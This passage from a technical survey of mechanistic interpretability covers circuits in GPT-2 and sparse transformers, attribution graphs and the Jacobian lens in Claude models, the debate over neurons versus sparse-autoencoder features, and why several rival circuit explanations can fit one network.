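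That accounts for five of the 16 neurons. Most of the others have too many strong connections for the same approach, and the small errors in the approximations grow as the neurons get more complicated. The Alignment Research Center would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. It also argues that fully understanding large language models requires first being able to understand networks like this one, because language models can easily do the same tasks. It would be odd for a method to fail on this network's 432 parameters but work on a model with billions, though a language model might do the tasks in a tidier way than such a small network.

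### One task in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a behaviour that a real language model, GPT-2 small, had learned from ordinary text. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its task was to predict the last word of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". This is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

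The researchers worked backwards from the output with a refined form of activation patching, which changes only what one part of the network sends to another. They found 26 heads that do most of the work. In effect, these heads find the name that occurs twice and choose the other one:

1. At the second "John", two duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. A second route supplies the same information. Previous token heads copy "John" onto the following word, "went", and induction heads, the kind that continue "ABABA", find that copy from the second "John".
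2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They use it to change the queries of the next group of heads, so that those heads pay less attention to either "John".
3. Three name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. On average they put 59% of their attention on the right name.

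Two more heads make the right answer less likely, possibly to stop the model from being too confident. Another eight are backups, which took over when the researchers removed all three name movers. As a result, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, though the researchers had expected the behaviour to collapse.

The circuit's results on the standard tests are mixed. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. The circuit alone reproduced 87% of this gap, and every head in it made some difference. In the stricter completeness test, the circuit and the full model stayed close when the researchers removed heads from both at random or a whole group at a time. But the circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which the researchers searched for the worst case. They found sets of heads whose removal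 left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original gap.

Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone, meaning how closely its score matches the full model's, would have led to the wrong choice. A simpler version, without the backup heads or the heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. But the simpler version did much worse than the 26-head circuit on the easier completeness tests.

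The explanation also omits the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left in place, even though removing every MLP after the first layer destroys the behaviour. The circuit explains why the model predicts "Mary" instead of "John", but not why it predicts a name, because they replaced the outputs of ablated heads with averages over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. Those averages preserve the information that a name should come next.

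The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, so this is only modest evidence of understanding.

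The 99.3% overstates how reliable the model is. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), it got only 79.7% of a different set of prompts right. A circuit that accounts for the model's average preference doesn't explain why it fails on the rest.

### Models trained to be easier to understand

Almost all of GPT-2's weights are non-zero, so each part of the model is connected to many others. To avoid this problem, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models with very few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from nearly all the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. When neurons have so few connections, a concept can't easily spread over many parts of the network.

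The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks that each required a simple choice, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

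The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as a value to copy the mark's type to the end of the string. A person can follow this account down to individual weights. The circuits do their tasks when everything else is ablated, and the model does badly when the circuits are removed. Gao and colleagues still think full confidence requires some form of causal scrubbing, because their ablations replace activations with averages, which can miss things.

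A second circuit led to better predictions than the one in GPT-2. It controls whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another adds a second closing bracket if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The full model did leave out the second bracket on long lists, and putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list could make it add one that wasn't needed. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

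Sparse models, though, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that anyone will be able to build a leading model this way. They analysed only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. They were less sure of the third, which tracks the type of a variable. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

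*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is a step towards explaining such models without first choosing a task to study. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are promising but early, and they show only that the two models share a signal, not a whole circuit.

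### Tracing one word in a commercial model

Anthropic's attribution graphs apply to much larger models, but each graph explains only one output token in one text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs rather than the activations at one point. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

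The original model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so these prompts were harder than average. Even so, the two models differed too often for the replacement to be used in place of the original in general.

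The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add an error term wherever its output differs from that of the real MLPs, and they fix the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on the input to another is simply

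A = a · w

where a is the first feature's activation and w is the total strength of the paths from it to the second. A feature's input is the sum of all the effects on it, so researchers can trace an output back through the features to the words of the prompt. An error term is a dead end because nothing explains where it came from. In one sample graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. The full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most important parts, and then group similar features by hand.

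One of these graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them, and the "rabbit" features then influenced both the final word and the earlier word "like". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

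The researchers then tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and changing these features had an effect only at the line break. In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the matching word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the features represent a planned word and the model uses them. It doesn't show that the model always plans, since Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

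Broader tests of the graphs gave weaker support. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another and the measured effects of ablations. When they changed activations in both the corrected replacement model and the original model, the results were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. The graphs are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test in the original model.

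Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is a rough judgement about prompts they chose, not a measure of how much of the model's behaviour they explained. They say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out why the model attends to one word and not another. For example, when the model gives the opposite of "small", the instruction to find an opposite seems to work partly by changing attention, which the graph can't show. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. Gao and colleagues say this made some progress, but that the results are usually still too tangled to give simple circuits. According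 to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, other groups have since built their own versions of the method for small open models, so outsiders can at least check how well it works on those models.

### Words the model could say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a simpler way to see some of a model's intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes the activations at any layer and ranks the words those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

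To build it, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer at that token and every later one, t′. They average these effects over many positions and a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

This gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by the matrix estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output step turns the result into scores for words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to the activation, which works less well in earlier layers. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out concepts the model could put into words in general, not just those that affect the next word in one text.

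Each word has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding up a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

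The spider direction might already have contained part of the answer "8", in which case the swap would be weak evidence of an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect at earlier layers, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it computes the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the J-lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the outside part did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space activations at their original values, so most of the outside part's effect also seems to pass through the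 J-space.

Some of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token over a wide range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The paper compares this pattern to global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes some information available for report and reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) also finds several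 close similarities, though the pattern would be useful for interpretability even without them.

These interventions meet Harding's three criteria for many concepts, because the concept is present, the model uses it, and researchers can make the model mistake it for another. But the lens produces a list of words rather than a circuit. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related or how the model arrived at "spider". It works best for concepts that are single tokens. Some lists make no sense to people, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. When the researchers used the same swap for different questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 with a stronger change. The swaps worked well for countries and poorly for numbers, and the researchers don't know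 whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens represents them badly.

### From one word to a whole task

Nearly all of these explanations concern how a model chooses one token. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand choices, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice. Some explanations span several tokens, such as how features at a line break influence a word several steps later, but none covers a whole long answer. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which builds on attribution graphs, uses short factual prompts and explicitly does not claim that its results extend to long written reasoning.

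Written reasoning makes this gap more important. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row per token. It can go further by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. In the J-space experiments, removing the strongest directions hurt performance on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. If the working contains the line "so the total is 42", an attribution graph for the final answer may show little more than the model copying 42. To explain the answer, researchers would also have to explain why the model wrote that line and the lines before it.

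Researchers can't assume that a model's written steps describe how it reached its answer. Attribution graphs show Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 along two routes: one estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out that it ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Information can also pass from one step to the next outside the text, because attention can retrieve activations from earlier tokens.

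Sampling also complicates explanation, because software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A perfect explanation of one step would show why "rabbit" had a probability of, say, 60%, but not why the software picked "habit" this time. That choice may change the rest of the poem. With two plausible choices at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, or about 10³⁰, so explaining one of them in detail may reveal little about what the model usually does.

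When a model uses tools, part of the explanation for its behaviour lies outside the model. Suppose an agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) runs a program's tests, reads an error message and edits a file. Knowing why it ran the tests isn't enough to explain the edit, which also depended on the error message from other software. An early misreading might also not matter until many turns later, when it leads the agent to delete the wrong file.

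Researchers may not need to explain every token in such a case. They could rerun the task from different points to find the few steps where a different choice would have changed the outcome, then study the model's internals at those steps. They would still have to show that the same mechanism operates in other runs, where the agent sees different files and makes different choices.

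## Are neurons or learned features the right units of explanation?

An explanation of a model can't be clearer than the parts it refers to. Suppose a circuit for the Colosseum prompt shows that one neuron raised the probability of "Rome". This explains something if the neuron is active only for Italian landmarks. But if it is also active for tax law and the word "although", the reader has learned little more than that one number affected another. Researchers therefore have to decide which parts to use before they can explain anything. Neurons come with the model, while features have to be found, usually by training a sparse autoencoder.

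### The case for learned features

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as the neuron for cats and cars seemed to. Most neurons in language models looked polysemantic. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated neurons and SAE features from a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for how well a clear hypothesis fitted their activity. The features had a median score of 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that argues for returning to neurons.

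The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. The small network described earlier, which compresses five features into two numbers, comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of five features. The matrix W compresses it to two numbers, Wᵀ expands these back to five, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, W gives the five features, in order, directions spaced evenly around a circle, each about 1.2 long, and every constant in b is −0.447. When only the first feature is on, its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours on the circle get 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two get negative results, which become zero. The network therefore recovers all five values from two numbers. But when the first and third features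 are on together, both of their results are negative and become zero, and the only nonzero output is 0.447 for the second feature, which is off. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues also explain why neurons might still be natural units. Ignoring the rescaling steps, someone could rotate every list in the residual stream and adjust the weights that read and write it without changing the model's behaviour. The individual entries of the stream therefore have no special meaning. An MLP applies its function to each neuron separately, which breaks this symmetry and may encourage features to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in toy networks, but said it was "very unclear" what to generalise to real ones.

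Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they could arise. In the simplest, two neurons carry two features, one in their sum and one in their difference, so both neurons respond to both features even though there are no more features than neurons. The model could also represent features non-linearly, or build up its representations without using separate features.

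### Problems with learned dictionaries

SAEs don't fully reproduce the activations they are meant to describe. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best SAEs then available into the residual stream usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit of features requires SAEs at several layers, which may degrade performance further. In the same discussion, Leo Gao mostly agreed, but also wanted to judge SAEs by whether people could say exactly when each dictionary entry is active. Neel Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs, and guessed that they could still be useful.

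The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, an entry for punctuation may split into entries for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the general category may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour. Even the narrower entries aren't basic units, because researchers can often approximate one as a mixture of a few simpler ones.

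A related problem is absorption, in which a general entry develops gaps. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an entry for female names that is active for "Mary" and "Jane" but not for "Lily", because "Lily" has its own entry. The penalty that SAEs use to keep most coefficients at zero encourages this. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as g + l, where g and l are perpendicular directions of length 1, g is shared by all female names, and l is specific to "Lily". With separate entries for g and l, the coefficients add up to 2. A single entry of length 1 pointing along g + l gives the same reconstruction with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. A monitor that relied on the "female names" entry would miss the name "Lily".

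According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), absorption is a form of splitting, because both turn overlapping categories into mutually exclusive ones, such as "Lily" and "female name other than Lily". If so, more careful training with the same objective won't remove the problem. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that one proof of absorption covers only a simplified family of dictionaries and doesn't show that the best possible dictionary would absorb anything. It also reports average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Researchers measured these rates against probes trained on human labels, however. If the model itself treats "Lily" as a special case, a dictionary that does the same is accurate, but this measure would still count it as absorption.

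Two SAEs can also learn different features when they differ only in their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one MLP in the model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. Older SAEs, which penalise the total size of their coefficients, were more consistent than newer ones, which keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

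Part of this disagreement may be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear between runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details, such as particular strings. In artificial data with known features, different runs found the same small subspaces but different directions within them. For instance, two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, in which case the right unit may be the plane.

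All these dictionaries assume that features are directions, and that adding more of a direction adds more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made common language models do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produced one behaviour, but whose sum produced a third, unrelated behaviour. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiments show how models can respond to added directions but don't measure how often this happens in ordinary text. Hewitt answers this objection by arguing that nobody has defined which directions count as natural, but accepts that some directions may still behave linearly.

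### Decomposing the weights

An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations may find patterns that are in the text but that the model doesn't use. Some researchers therefore decompose the weights instead. In one common form, they write a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the direction v is in its input and writes that amount of the direction u. A training procedure searches for parts that add up to the original matrix, with only a few mattering for any one input. If the sum is exact, there is no error term to explain. Neurons already provide one such sum, since each neuron in an MLP writes a fixed direction to the residual stream, and the procedure tests whether another sum is simpler.

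Goodfire, an interpretability company, has applied a version called VPD to language models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons, whereas heavy superposition there should have produced more. This is only indirect evidence, because a method that overlooked some parts would also give a low count. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream instead, where models have more need to compress. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each all write to the same 1,600 numbers. Linsefors thinks that superposition in the MLPs as well would create too much interference.

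### The case that neurons are already legible

Earlier comparisons may have underestimated how well neurons work as units of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that previous studies usually measured the output of an MLP, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". Circuits of SAE features were about as small.

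In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons. A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, but these results removed one of the main reasons for replacing neurons with learned features.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers had misread the evidence that led them to give up on neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A second example, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, seemed to show the model storing information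 about cars in neurons for dogs, for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its final uses look unrelated, but each developed from the one before. Superposition would instead allow a network to combine almost any features that rarely occur together, so knowing one of a neuron's uses would be little help in predicting the others.

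The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture and kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. They didn't combine unrelated things, which they should have done if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing.

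This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't the main problem in InceptionV1, although "easy to interpret" is still a person's judgement. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, another image model, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reasonably attribute this result to AlexNet's architecture, which dates from 2012.

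For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. They suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Poles are the positive and negative sides of a neuron. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is a product,

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the MLP's input, g and u are learned directions, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output direction instead of adding it.

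Cammarata contrasts the 90% with a 2023 project at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That project used GPT-4 to write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then to predict the neuron's activations from the description. A neuron counted only if the predictions matched the real activations well enough, so a bad description could make a clear neuron fail. The 2026 audit judged whether the activations on each side of a neuron had a common purpose, so a neuron with two unrelated purposes, one on each side, would pass twice. We therefore can't tell from the two numbers how much clearer models, better tools and an easier test each contributed to the increase.

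Cammarata says that the 90% depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job, and advises readers to treat it as a rough guide. A closer look can change whether a neuron's jobs seem related. One neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. This correction was reasonable, but a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two things, so it matters whether the connections predict anything new.

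### Testing descriptions of neurons

Goodfire ran such tests the following month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer is divided into groups of neurons called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team then traced which earlier parts of the model activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

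Software agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage.
- A model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

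The first test is fairly easy to pass, because the description "football" would separate football reports from random text even if the neuron responded only to goalkeepers. Writing text that sets a new record is much harder with a wrong description, and the second test checks the neuron's effect on the model as well as its activity. Both give real support to the claim that people can describe what individual neurons do, at least when the neurons are strongly active.

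A 2.9% rise in loss may also matter more than it sounds. In the earlier invented example of effective compute, the intact model had a loss of 2.0, of which 0.3 was reducible. A 2.9% rise would add 0.058 to that loss, making the model about as good as one trained with 31% of the compute. The real figure depends on this model's scaling curve, but the weak activations probably do something useful.

The number of neurons that matter is still very large. In the post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous account inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other model families that don't use a mixture of experts.

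Goodfire's own result also looks less sparse when more of the model's neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left out one expert that the model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share the model needs to 12%.

The choice of text could matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Researchers want explanations partly to predict how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary web pages may not help with a prompt written to confuse the model.

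In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using the J-lens to turn its output direction into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Evangelist. Its output is the same in both cases, although the inputs seem unrelated. Researchers have usually relied on automated descriptions of when a neuron is active, but such a description of this neuron doesn't mention "John".

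Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By moving outputs from one layer to another, they also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. These findings suggest that many neurons with confusing inputs have a clear effect, which answers a specific objection to neurons. They don't explain why password tools and Gospels activate the same neuron. The J-lens also shows only what a model could put into words, so some outputs may mix in things it can't detect. Shone and Dunlap use neurons for steering and detection in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

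### Do legible parts make a legible whole?

Several researchers thought Cammarata's essay promised too much. *Media Monitor* reports three reactions from October, before Goodfire and the Anthropic group had published their technical results. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' computations, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability.

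The November papers partly answer Potts, because they test claims that the essay supported mainly with examples. They do much less to answer Hilton. His 0.01% is a rough estimate, since there is no agreed way to count inner workings, but it could be right even if 90% of neurons had clear descriptions. Every instruction in a compiled program has an exact one-line description, yet people can still struggle to work out what a large program does. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 286,000 neurons needed for one token form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but researchers would have to find the ones that do and explain how they work together.

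A neuron's output can have a clear meaning even when the computation is spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them individually, but no single neuron stored the answer. Neurons are also found only in the MLPs, so describing all of them wouldn't explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another. Attention heads performed most of the computation in GPT-2's circuit for choosing "Mary".

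The connections between clear parts can also be misleading. Researchers can calculate a direct connection between two features by comparing the direction one writes with the direction the other reads. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even a perfect set of features would have to connect through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Some connections would therefore be side effects of this compression, useless or even harmful. Two features that are never active together could appear strongly connected. Anthropic earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. The same problem could affect neurons, since they connect through the same stream.

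Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire's simulation test replaces one neuron at a time, and extending it to whole layers could help show how much combinations matter.

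## Could a convincing explanation be wrong?

A clear explanation that has passed a test can still be wrong. Several contradictory explanations might pass the same test, in which case passing it doesn't show which one is right. The method might also produce a plausible explanation for any network, including one that has learned nothing.

### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and outputs 1 if either is true. Méloux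 and colleagues wanted to know whether the field's usual tests would show which algorithm the network used, and where in the network it ran.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute. Working this way, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Other researchers start with an algorithm and search for activations that correspond to its steps, testing each match by swapping activations between runs. Méloux and colleagues tried this with only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

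The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't remove the problem of competing explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

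A simpler example, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), shows how such ties arise. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B. Its output is

Y = A OR B

so Y always equals X. Suppose a researcher tests each circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The circuit with only A passes, because B is 0 and Y equals A. The circuit with only B passes too, and so does the circuit with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter, since A and B play identical roles.

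The researcher can distinguish between these explanations by setting one neuron directly. If X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons is consistent with both results.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses to their results. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the model, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but predict the same motion. Or they could add stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and to justify anything it leaves out.

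These responses overlap more than they seem to. Someone who believed the A-only explanation might try to stop the behaviour by removing A, but it would continue because of B. Reliable control therefore requires ruling out many of the same rival explanations as finding the true mechanism does. Leaving several explanations open does no harm if they predict the same result for every intervention anyone might want to make.

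### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

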